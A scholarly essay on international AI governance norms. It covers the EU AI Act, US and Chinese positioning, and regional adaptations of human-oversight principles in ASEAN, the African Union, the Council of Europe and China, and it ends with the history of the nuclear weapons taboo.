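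The AI Act fits Manners' description. Its drafters wrote that AI should be human-centred and in line with the EU's values. They banned a few uses and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that public bodies use to decide who receives benefits. The legal scholar Anu Bradford explains the EU's influence differently, through what she calls the Brussels effect. Companies that want to sell in the EU's large market have to follow its rules and often find it cheaper to follow them everywhere, so the rules can spread even where people don't admire European values.

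Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. That July a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported. The European Commission had argued, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. But it proposed the delay as part of a wider effort to lighten regulation, a few months after the heads of several dozen European companies had asked for a pause.

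The EU postponed protections for job applicants and benefit claimants just as they were about to become expensive, which counts against a strong version of Manners' claim. It did not repeal them, though, and the same package added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. These bans fit the EU's self-image, but few European companies will lose money because of them, so they are weak evidence that the self-image can outweigh economic interests.

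The EU's self-image had also begun to change. In April 2025 the Commission published an "AI Continent Action Plan", which aims to make Europe a leading builder of AI and proposes very large data centres. Officials who think of Europe as a late starter will weigh the cost of regulation differently from those who think of it as a defender of rights, so a constructivist could attribute the delay to identity. A sceptic would reply that officials redescribed Europe only because its companies were falling behind. The same economic worries preceded both the new self-image and the delay, so the order of events cannot show which explanation is right. Identity probably helps explain why the EU legislated so early and so broadly, but economic interest explains the timetable better.

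### Whether Europe changed American AI ethics

If the EU is a normative power, other governments should start to think more like Europeans. Harrison (2024), in *International Norm Dynamics of AI Ethics*, tested this by comparing official European and American documents from 2018 to 2023. Donald Trump's executive order of early 2019 mentioned trustworthy AI but was mainly about innovation and security. Another order, which he signed in December 2020, listed ethical principles for federal agencies. By January 2023 the American standards agency, NIST, had published a voluntary framework that listed characteristics of trustworthy AI, nearly all of which were also in the EU's definition. Harrison concludes that the United States had moved substantially towards the European approach, though without a binding law.

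Harrison then looked for evidence of how the EU might have caused this. He found no sign of coercion. He also rejected learning, which would require American officials to have seen the European approach as a success. An American white paper had cited the EU's guidelines, but only alongside the OECD's principles and Trump's 2020 order. Harrison accepted emulation, in which officials copy an approach because they think it appropriate. His evidence was that American officials had appealed to human rights and values in their documents from the beginning and increasingly discussed AI's risks. He found stronger evidence of competition. American officials repeatedly said AI needed public trust to spread and bring economic benefits, which gave them a commercial reason to adopt Europe's language of trustworthiness.

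Harrison found no document that cited European influence as the reason for an American decision. He acknowledges that documents cannot reveal all the motives behind them, that he may have overestimated emulation, and that he did not look for the influence of other countries. The case for emulation is weaker than he allows, because Americans have their own long tradition of appealing to rights and did not need to copy the EU's. Both sides also endorsed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019. They may have converged partly because they had negotiated the same text, although Harrison thinks the EU influenced that text too.

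Later events also fit competition better than emulation. If American officials had come to think the European approach was right, some of them should have defended it when it became unfashionable. Instead, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. NIST's framework survived, but the administration's action plan that July called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A government that adopts ethical language to help sell AI can be expected to drop that language once it seems to get in the way.

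### American leadership

American officials of both parties have called their country the leader in AI. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (Kratsios, 2025), Trump's science adviser described a national effort to remain the leader and become "the global partner of choice". In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he called America the only AI superpower both willing and able to empower its partners. According to Anews' *US totally rejects any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026), by September 2026 America was "the leader in frontier superintelligence", and Kratsios saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures.

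A country's stable self-image cannot by itself explain a change in its position. In March 2024 the United States drafted the UN General Assembly's resolution on safe AI, but in September 2026 Trump told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Both administrations saw the United States as a leader in AI, but Biden's officials took leadership to mean writing rules that others would follow, while Trump's take it to mean building the best technology without asking anyone's permission.

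Trump's officials also appeal to national sovereignty. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* quotes Kratsios praising "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear" and telling other governments to regulate for their own people, as the United States would for Americans. This appeal echoes the much older American suspicion of international bodies that kept the country out of the League of Nations.

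The sceptical reading is strong here because global limits would restrict American companies more than any others, and the administration wants to sell their products. Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* summarises the lesson he drew from 5G networks. The Chinese company Huawei became the default supplier in much of the world, and many countries then found its equipment too cumbersome to replace, even when they knew of the security concerns. Kratsios concluded that American AI should become the default first.

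The administration has also redefined sovereignty to suit this aim, and under its definitions a country can become sovereign by buying American technology. In *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (The White House, 2026), Kratsios says that real AI sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people, and promotes the American AI Exports Program. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, offered countries "innovation sovereignty" in place of control over their own supply chains.

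Interest does not explain why Washington is hostile to UN bodies that have no power over it. *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that after a similar speech by Kratsios in September 2025, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that regulation would stay with sovereign states and that the UN would only provide platforms for cooperation. A government concerned only with its interests could have joined these platforms and ignored whatever it disliked. By refusing, Washington gave China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, who spoke next, the chance to present China as the UN's supporter.

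This hostility may come from a self-image that Trump shares with many of his voters. But Kratsios also gave a strategic reason in 2026, warning that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". If he expects weak international bodies to become powerful, opposing them early is a sensible way to protect American companies.

### China as a responsible major power

Chinese officials have called their country a responsible major power since the late 1990s, when other governments praised it for not devaluing its currency during the Asian financial crisis. They also present China as a developing country that defends others against domination. Li Yan, a researcher at a Chinese state think tank, summarises Beijing's AI policy in similar terms in *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026), a journal launched by a centre at Fudan University. She writes that China's Global AI Governance Initiative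 gives development and security equal importance and emphasises respect for sovereignty.

Officials seem to choose among these roles according to their audience. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, accused "certain major Powers" of a "quest for digital hegemony" and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'*. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that when the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun discussed Washington that May, he called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers". That status makes China an unusual representative of countries that have been left behind.

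Fu's demands suit China's interests. He wants open-source AI, and Chinese companies win users abroad by releasing models that anyone can download. He objects to technological exclusion, and American export controls deny China the best chips. Beijing wants the central role in governing AI to go to the UN, where China has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly.

China's absence from the Finnish-Norwegian call is harder to reconcile with its self-image, since the call asked UN members to explore an international institution. Beijing may prefer institutions it designs itself. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai for its headquarters. China's self-image would face a harder test if its companies overtook the Americans, because they would then have more to lose by sharing their models.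 If they kept their best models private and Beijing raised no objection, it would be hard to believe that concern for poorer countries had been the reason for sharing.

### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China also disagree about what to call their talks on AI. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 24 September 2026 and agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Chinese officials said they valued Washington's use of the new term, but they did not adopt it.

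Trump had told the General Assembly two days earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that he hoped the rest of the world would adopt his term. His term presents AI as a triumph, and he said in the same speech that the United States leads China in it "by a lot". If other countries adopted the term, the US government would also have chosen the technology's name.

Trump's name for AI also blurs a distinction that matters to campaigners, who use "superintelligence" only for AI that greatly surpasses humans. If the word covers every AI system, a call to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a call to ban chatbots. There is no evidence that Trump intended this, but it could make the campaigners' demand harder to explain.

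The term "AI Dialogue" keeps the vocabulary that governments use at the UN. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes Guo, who described the talks as an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. This wording presents the two governments as equals, with neither leading. Guo also presented the talks as a pathway to AI "for good and for all", and repeated that the UN should be central to a fairer system. Beijing was describing the dialogue as a contribution to global governance only days after Kratsios said that dialogue must not lead to global governance.

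Four months earlier, after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the White House had adopted a Chinese phrase, describing the two countries' relationship as one of "strategic stability". The German Marshall Fund's *Beijing Wrote the Script* assumes that China pushed for the wording and that the White House probably took it for diplomatic boilerplate. The fund expects Beijing to use the phrase against any American action it dislikes. Chinese diplomats who think of wording this way would have reason to be careful about Trump's new phrase.

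Both names have more ordinary explanations. Chinese laws and ministries already use the ordinary term for AI, and officials had little reason to change it for a foreign president, while Trump likes renaming things. The names also seem to have had little effect on the agenda. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release, how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" and how to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Both governments have reason to fear these dangers regardless of national identity. Shared interests therefore explain why they are talking, and identity explains, at most, how each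 describes the talks to others. The difference could still matter in an emergency if the two governments disagreed about which incidents the channel covers.

### Britain as convener and India as a voice for poorer countries

British governments of both main parties have tried to bring others together on AI. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, hosted the Bletchley summit and invited China despite objections within his party. Andy Burnham, from Labour, hopes to broker a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20. Other countries have largely accepted this role, at least to the extent of attending.

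Convening gives a medium-sized country like Britain more influence than its industry could, and it costs little. But Britain is also a close ally of the United States. When the two roles conflicted in Paris in February 2025, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit declaration, although it gave different reasons. Either role could explain Britain's absence from the Finnish-Norwegian call, and its conduct at the G20 should help show which matters more. If most members want a text on frontier AI that Washington opposes, a British government that takes its role as convener seriously will have to go against its ally.

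India claimed to speak for developing countries when it chaired the G20 in 2023 and secured a permanent seat for the African Union. It made a similar claim at its AI summit in February 2026, where the declaration emphasized sharing AI's benefits with all humanity. At the same summit, India and the United States signed an "AI Opportunity Partnership" and the Pax Silica Declaration, part of an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and other hardware. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* quotes the two countries' promise of an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship".

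Unlike India, most poorer countries can't offer Washington a large market and a supply of engineers in return for American technology. Indian officials could still argue that these countries gain from it, and Kratsios did announce new funding to help them build infrastructure. Military AI is a better test of whether India's self-image guides its policy, because there India's interests differ from those of most developing countries. In December 2023 India was one of four countries to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which most developing countries supported. India has disputed borders with China and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed. It seems to follow its self-image on access to AI, where doing so also serves its interests, but to put security first when the two conflict.

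### Responsible smaller powers

Finland, Norway, Canada and Singapore signed the September call. None of them has a leading frontier AI developer, so their support fits the realist observation that weaker states favour law because they cannot rely on force. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, came close to saying this at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when he urged middle powers to act together so that larger powers would not decide for them.

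Most UN members share this interest but few signed, so it does not explain who did. Brazil, for example, did not sign, although its president told the General Assembly the day after the launch that AI needed regulation. The signatories' self-images may partly explain the difference. Norway has mediated in foreign conflicts for decades, and Canada began the political process that led to the landmine treaty, popularly known as the Ottawa Treaty. However, the list of signatories may also reflect whom the Finnish and Norwegian leaders knew well enough to contact.

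Canada's position has probably changed faster than its self-image. In June 2025 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on economic benefits. Fifteen months later Canada signed a call for mandatory testing. The attack on Hugging Face happened between these two events, and fear of another attack explains the change more simply than national identity does.

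Singapore took a small risk by signing. It usually avoids choosing between the United States and China, and it has offered both a neutral place to discuss AI safety. In May 2025 it published a list of research priorities that scientists from both countries had helped to write. Signing the text put Singapore on record as wanting something that neither government had accepted, although it did not favour one over the other.

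Finland's and Norway's decisions about the landmine treaty offer the most useful comparison, although they don't concern AI. Both countries border Russia and like to be seen as responsible members of the international community. Finland joined the treaty only in 2012 and gave notice in 2025 that it would leave. Norway, which had hosted the negotiations on the treaty's text in 1997, chose to stay. A constructivist would say the treaty had become part of Norway's national identity. But Finland's border with Russia is more than six times as long as Norway's, so Norway also gave up less by staying.

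## How regions adapt and dispute global AI principles

Nearly every government has accepted the AI principles of the OECD or UNESCO, and several regions have since written their own versions. These versions share much of their vocabulary but place different duties on governments and companies. Constructivists use the term "localization" for the way local actors reshape a foreign norm. Localization can help a norm become established, but it can also change the norm so much that little except its name remains.

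### Resisting, adapting or replacing a foreign norm

Acharya (2004) argued in *How Ideas Spread* that many local beliefs are legitimate, and criticised earlier research for treating the spread of norms as good global ideas overcoming bad local ones. He argued that people judge a foreign norm by what it would do to their own institutions. They resist it if they think it would undermine those institutions, but it may replace a local norm they have already lost faith in. Chinese reformers turned against foot-binding around 1900 because they already wanted to improve women's status as part of strengthening the nation. A campaign against female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed because nationalists regarded the practice as part of their identity.

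Localization is most likely between these extremes, when people think their own norms are sound but do not cover a new problem. They usually resist the foreign norm at first. Then trusted local advocates, whom Acharya calls "insider proponents", present it as useful. These advocates prune the norm by cutting the parts that conflict with local beliefs, and graft the rest onto norms that people already follow. If this works, they set up new institutions or procedures in which the local influence is still clear, and outsiders may come to respect the local norms more.

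Acharya's main case was the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Around 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed an Asian security organisation similar to a European one. ASEAN's governments feared it would undermine practices such as informal cooperation and limiting the role of outside powers. A network of Southeast Asian think tanks then reworked the idea, keeping the principle of talking to potential adversaries but dropping the legalistic security measures and the European link between security and domestic politics. The resulting ASEAN Regional Forum first met in 1994. ASEAN led the forum, whose members included the United States, China and Russia.

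In 1998 Thailand proposed that ASEAN's members be freer to discuss one another's internal affairs. The proposal was closer to what powerful Western states wanted, and an economic crisis had just shaken confidence in ASEAN's old ways. But it conflicted with the norm of non-interference and led to only a few weak measures. Acharya's comparison is evidence against the view that weaker states simply adopt what stronger ones want. It does less to rule out explanations based on self-interest, since non-interference protects the governments that profess it, and the security forum gave ASEAN a prominent role without requiring it to give up much.

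### Rules that protect autonomy

Acharya (2011), in *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders*, described a related practice called norm subsidiarity, in which local actors write their own rules to protect themselves from domination, neglect or abuse by more powerful actors. His main example was the Bandung Conference of 1955, where a group of Asian and African leaders led by India's Jawaharlal Nehru opposed Cold War military alliances. Localization mainly changes how people behave at home, whereas the leaders at Bandung also wanted to change how the great powers treated them.

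Southeast Asian leaders now talk about AI in a similar way. In November 2026, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines said, "We do not accept that ASEAN should just be customers to the AI revolution," according to the Daily Tribune's *Philippines Advances Digital Trade and Energy Cooperation Under ASEAN Chairship* (2026). He wanted the region to help guide the technology's development.

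China makes the same kind of appeal. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". But a small state that adopted Chinese models and standards to avoid depending on American ones could end up depending on China. In 2025 China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) calls an emerging institution. One way to test China's claim is to see whether poorer members can overrule it on the organisation's standards. If they can, the organisation will protect their autonomy as well as China's.

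### Disputing a norm and disputing its application

Governments that adapt a norm often argue about it, and some of these arguments damage the norm more than others. *Things we lost in the fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) distinguishes two kinds of dispute. Disputes over application concern whether the norm covers a particular situation and what it requires there, while disputes over validity concern whether anyone should have to follow it at all.

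Disputes over how a norm applies are unsurprising because its drafters cannot foresee every case. These disputes leave the norm's authority intact and often clarify its meaning. But if many governments deny that the norm is valid, others lose their grounds for condemning a breach. Those other governments may eventually stop describing such acts as breaches, and then more governments will feel free to commit them.

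Deitelhoff and Zimmermann used the ban on commercial whaling to illustrate the difference between disputing how a norm applies and disputing whether it is valid. Japan at first said that its hunts were scientific research, which the rules allowed. The dispute later shifted towards whether whaling should be banned at all, and in 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling. Their other case was the responsibility to protect, the norm that states should protect people from mass atrocities. After NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, Brazil proposed stricter conditions for using force under this norm. Brazil accepted that the norm was valid and disputed only how to apply it.

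The later book *International Norm Disputes* (2023) extends the comparison to six norms, including those against torture and the slave trade. It finds that norms tend to weaken when challengers dispute their central claims, and stay robust when the dispute is about application and does not become permanent. Causation may partly run the other way, since a government that has already decided to break a norm has a motive to deny its validity. However, the book finds that in its modern cases, challengers went from disputing a norm's application to disputing its validity when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly.

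That finding matters for AI because many countries have had little say in its governance. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. If these governments come to see AI norms as rules that others wrote for them, they may reject the norms themselves rather than just ask for exceptions. So far they have seldom rejected them. The clearest challenge to the norms' validity comes from the US government, which rejects any global governance of AI.

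### Five regional approaches

The regional texts differ first in their legal force.

| Text | Legal force | Characteristic passage or aim |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024, expanded in 2025) | Voluntary | Developers "need to adhere to applicable national laws and regulations" |
| African Union Continental AI Strategy (2024) | Non-binding plan for 2025–2030 | "Local first", with AI for African needs, languages and skills |
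| Latin American declarations of Santiago (2023) and Montevideo (2024) | Political commitments | Regional coordination and a stronger voice abroad |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Binding on states that ratify it | Each party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on certain uses |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) and Action Plan (2025) | Political proposals | Respect for sovereignty and access to technology |

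ASEAN's Guide has seven principles, which *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) considers similar to the OECD's. Its drafters mainly removed the means of enforcement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the Guide's voluntary best practices for companies with the EU's AI Act, which includes compliance obligations. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Guide also leaves each member's laws in place.

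European officials had wanted stricter rules, and in 2023 they toured Asian capitals to promote the EU's approach. But Reuters reported that October that ASEAN's draft listed no unacceptable uses and asked companies to consider cultural differences. ASEAN had also sent the draft to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The light rules may reflect ASEAN's habit of informality or its members' wish to attract investment. ASEAN's own magazine emphasizes the second explanation, describing the Guide as "business-friendly" in a title in its *The ASEAN Economic Community Digest*.

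ASEAN's digital trade policy helps separate these explanations. In November 2026 its members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which sets common rules on e-commerce, electronic payments and data, so they are willing to accept formal rules when they expect to gain from trade. In SunStar's *Asean regional AI policy eyed amid digital economy pact signing* (2026), a Philippine trade official said that ASEAN's agreements on AI typically fall under economic and technical cooperation, such as training workers, and that members would negotiate specific projects later. A general dislike of formality can't be the main reason for this light approach to AI, though ASEAN governments may still resent outside scrutiny of how they use it at home.

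The African Union's AI strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, connects AI to the union's long-term development plan, Agenda 2063, and covers investment, skills and infrastructure as well as protection against harm. This is grafting, because it ties AI principles to goals such as better farming or schools, which may matter more to a minister than algorithmic fairness. The strategy is also partly an example of subsidiarity, because it responds to the worry that Africans would depend on foreign systems that serve their languages and cultures poorly.

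Latin American governments cut less from the global principles. About twenty of them agreed to the Santiago Declaration at a meeting UNESCO helped organise, and they followed UNESCO's principles closely. They added concerns about the region's diversity and began work on a regional council. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the Montevideo Declaration, which followed a year later, as encouraging regional coordination and high-level dialogue. Neither declaration is binding, so national laws will be better evidence of what these governments accept.

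The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, also adapted general principles to local tradition when the drafters of its convention grafted them onto European human rights law. This localization is easy to overlook because European norms are often treated as the global standard from which others depart.

### Human oversight in four texts

UNESCO's members agreed in 2021 that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". They accepted that people may let AI act alone in limited contexts, but said that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to it. They also wanted the public, as well as a system's operator, to take part in oversight. The table compares four regional texts with this standard.

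| Text | Kept | Cut or narrowed | Added | Closest step in Acharya's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN Guide | People decide how much AI does alone | The rule on life-and-death decisions | Three levels of human involvement | Pruning, and grafting onto business risk management |
| African Union strategy | AI should serve people | Detail on who supervises a particular decision | Jobs, skills, languages and African ownership | Grafting onto development policy, with some subsidiarity |
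| Council of Europe convention | Oversight and accountability | Duties for private companies, and national security uses | Legal remedies and reports by governments | Grafting onto human rights law |
| Chinese initiative and action plan | AI should stay under human control | Oversight by the public | National sovereignty | Pruning and grafting, with the language of subsidiarity |

ASEAN (2024) distinguishes three levels of human involvement in AI decisions: in the loop, over the loop and out of the loop. A doctor who makes a diagnosis with help from software is in the loop. A driver using satellite navigation is over the loop, because the software sets the route but the driver can ignore it. People are out of the loop when a shop's website recommends products without anyone checking the recommendations. The company assesses the risk and chooses the level. According to the US-ASEAN Business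 Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the ASEAN guide recommends keeping a human in the loop for high-risk systems.

This scheme gives an engineer clearer instructions than UNESCO's general language. But a company that wants to save on staff can rate its own system as low-risk, and the Guide gives nobody the power to overrule it. Disputes over what oversight requires could therefore continue indefinitely at individual companies. *International Norm Disputes* found that norms stay robust only if disputes over their application do not become permanent, so these disputes could weaken the norm even though everyone in ASEAN accepts it.

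The three levels came from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in January 2019. Singapore was the insider proponent, and its influence continued when ASEAN (2025) extended the Guide to generative AI. The extension's sections on safety research and AI for the public good match the last two of nine subjects in a 2024 Singaporean framework. However, Singapore's original framework appeared before the OECD's and UNESCO's principles, and a Singaporean official sat in the OECD's expert group. ASEAN was adapting ideas that one of its own members had helped to develop, which fits poorly with a model in which norms arrive from outside.

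ASEAN leaders' newest text, a declaration of 15 November 2026 on small businesses, keeps human oversight among its aims for AI governance, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth*. But the declaration asks members to pursue these aims through voluntary frameworks under their own laws. The 2025 guide puts frontier and systemic risks under the heading "for Future Consideration". ASEAN still mostly treats human oversight as checking the decisions of ordinary business software, and has postponed the question of keeping control over the most capable models.

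African governments changed the principle differently. "People-centred" AI, one of the strategy's guiding principles, means both that AI should respect people's rights and that Africans should benefit from it and help build it. Someone in Lagos could therefore object to a foreign system that performs badly in Yoruba, even if a human supervises every decision. The norm is broader as a result, but it gives a hospital manager less help in deciding who should check a diagnosis.

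The Council of Europe is the only one of the four to have made oversight a duty under international law. Its convention requires parties to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". This clause does not include the word "human", and the convention's explanatory report mentions human review of decisions that affect human rights as just one example of a safeguard. The convention gives governments latitude over private companies and also lets them exempt activities that protect national security. These exceptions came partly from negotiators who wanted the United States to join, so they reflect bargaining more than local belief.

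China's wording is the most absolute. Under the 2023 initiative, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but the initiative does not specify which humans. Chinese officials had used a similar phrase, "secure and controllable", since at least 2014 in policies that favoured domestic computer equipment over foreign products. To officials familiar with that phrase, control over AI may mean the state's control over technology as well as a person's ability to switch off a machine. The 2025 action plan includes safety and controllability alongside respect for national sovereignty. A government could follow both principles while giving its citizens no say in how it uses AI.

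None of these texts rejects human oversight, so Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would classify the disputes as being about application. They would expect such disputes over this norm because it is abstract and, unlike a simple prohibition, requires people to act.

### Whether local ownership strengthens a norm

Supporters of localization argue that people are more likely to keep a norm if they have helped to shape it. Officials who can present human oversight as a Singaporean or African idea do not have to defend it as a foreign demand. Acharya also thinks localization may make deeper change easier later, as people get used to a new norm and resist it less. But he sets no time limit for this, so a norm that stays weak for decades could still count as being in the early stages of change.

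ASEAN's human rights commission, which dates from 2009, suggests that the weak stage can last a long time. Ridani and Sundrijo call the commission a case of "limited norm localization". It can consult but cannot investigate abuses, and the members' commitment to consensus and non-interference made it ineffective in responding to the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Ruland, in *Constructing Regionalism Domestically*, similarly concluded that Indonesia's foreign policy elite borrowed European ideas of regional integration but combined them with older local worldviews. He argues that regional organisations may come to resemble one another in rhetoric and structure without sharing the same norms. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann add that research on localization had not examined how it affects a norm's stability worldwide.

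A single clause can determine whether a global norm keeps its substance when a country adapts it. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of automated decisions about them. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a requirement that a human carry out the review, so a company can respond with another automated check. A bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would restore human review for high-risk AI, and *Pluralism in AI Governance* (2026) notes the bill's emphasis on users' rights. If the final law keeps human review despite objections from business, local politics will have strengthened the norm.

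Vietnam went further than ASEAN's Guide requires in December 2025, when its National Assembly passed an AI law that includes the principle that people should keep control over AI. This is some evidence that local policymakers have adopted the norm as their own, though the drafters also studied laws from outside the region, so the Guide may have contributed little. How the government applies the law to its own systems will be better evidence than the text, because a rule that restrains only companies poses little threat to a one-party state.

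Budgets are another test, since governments rarely keep paying for something they adopted only for show. Malay Mail's *Asean set to adopt AI safety network at 47th summit in 2026* (2025) reports that ASEAN's secretary-general hoped to establish a regional AI safety network by early 2026. A network with its own staff, money and access to models could develop regional expertise, while one that met once a year to exchange presentations would resemble the human rights commission. The $60 billion AI fund that African governments proposed in Kigali in April 2025 is a similar test. Money from their own treasuries would be better evidence of ownership than money from foreign donors, who may have chosen the priorities.

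The most practical regional work may come from banks. In November 2026 ASEAN's banking associations agreed to draw up a common baseline for AI governance and a plan with deliverables and responsibilities, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026). Differences in national rules make it harder for banks to use AI across borders, and the associations want to reduce them, so self-interest is enough to explain the project. The baseline would be evidence of a norm if it required a person to review refused loans and banks kept doing this even after automated refusals became cheaper and no less accurate.

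## How the nuclear and chemical weapons taboos formed and how strong they are

Governments can accept human oversight of AI and still argue for years about what it requires. It is easier to tell whether an army has used poison gas or a nuclear bomb, so the near-absence of these weapons from modern war is the best-known evidence for constructivists who think norms can restrain powerful states. They call the prohibitions taboos, meaning that officials normally rule out using the weapons before weighing the advantages and disadvantages. Critics reply that armies have held back out of fear or because the weapons were of little use.

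### How nuclear use came to need a special excuse

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, compared American decisions in four wars where leaders had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. She defined the taboo as a belief about nuclear use, separate from the record of non-use, and looked for it in what officials told one another. She also examined who had to justify their position. If a taboo was forming, the burden of proof should have moved from those who opposed using the bomb to those who favored it.

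In 1945 opponents of using the atomic bomb had to justify their position, because most officials who knew of the bomb assumed that the United States would use it as soon as it was ready. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that it had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. American bombers had already burned much of Tokyo in March, killing at least 80,000 people. But the day after the attack on Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing, telling his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he put the weapons under civilian control. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) argues that such decisions set the bomb apart before any norm against it existed, although Truman also began an immense nuclear build-up.

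By the Korean War, advocates of atomic weapons were meeting objections that had little to do with military results. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff had practical reasons for holding back in 1950: they had few bombs, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official warned that even if an atomic attack achieved the same results as a conventional one, its effect on world opinion would be "vastly different". When Truman let slip that the bomb was under consideration, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, hurried to Washington.

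President Eisenhower saw atomic weapons as a cheap way to end the Korean War, and by 1953 the United States had more than a thousand of them. That March, he agreed with John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". Dulles admitted that they could not use the bomb given world opinion at the time. Both men were speaking privately to colleagues, so they had no obvious reason to invent a taboo they disliked.

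Even so, the taboo may not have decided the outcome in Korea. In May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for attacking China if peace talks failed. As one general described it, American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons. This would have broken both taboos. China agreed to a truce a few weeks later. Tannenwald concludes that the taboo prevented a casual decision to use the bomb and so bought time.

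Vietnam is stronger evidence, because the United States accepted defeat there without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, later judged that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways, quite possibly killing fewer people than the war did. He said fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation had played very little part in the decision not to use them. Officials did worry that a nuclear attack would bring China into the war. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also thought nuclear weapons morally objectionable, and said he had privately advised both presidents never to use them first. That advice contradicted the official policy, which America's allies relied on.

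By his own account, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, described some hypothetical weapons for use in Vietnam to State Department planners in 1965. A nuclear explosion would propel metal projectiles, so people at the target would experience only conventional effects. In one version, the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners were still unanimously opposed. Cohen concluded that they objected to exploding any nuclear device in war, regardless of where it exploded or what effects it had. He was trying to win the planners over and may have overlooked other objections, but neither fear of retaliation nor concern for Vietnamese civilians explains their reaction well.

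President Nixon seems to have had no such scruples. In 1969 his aides planned Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. He cancelled it after huge protests in the United States. Nixon was weighing how other people's disapproval would hurt him, so a taboo may have restrained him even if he did not share it. But the protesters opposed the whole war, so it is hard to say how much the possibility of nuclear strikes mattered.

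By the 1991 Gulf War, senior officials were defending the taboo themselves. When Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, asked about nuclear options, General Colin Powell replied, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that", an example of the logic of appropriateness. President George H. W. Bush had privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, though his government hinted to Iraq that it might.

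Realists answer that the United States did not need nuclear weapons to defeat Iraq. Tannenwald accepts this, but argues that American leaders had developed conventional alternatives partly because of the nuclear stigma. That is plausible, but generals would have wanted more accurate conventional weapons anyway, so the Gulf War is weaker evidence of a taboo than Vietnam.

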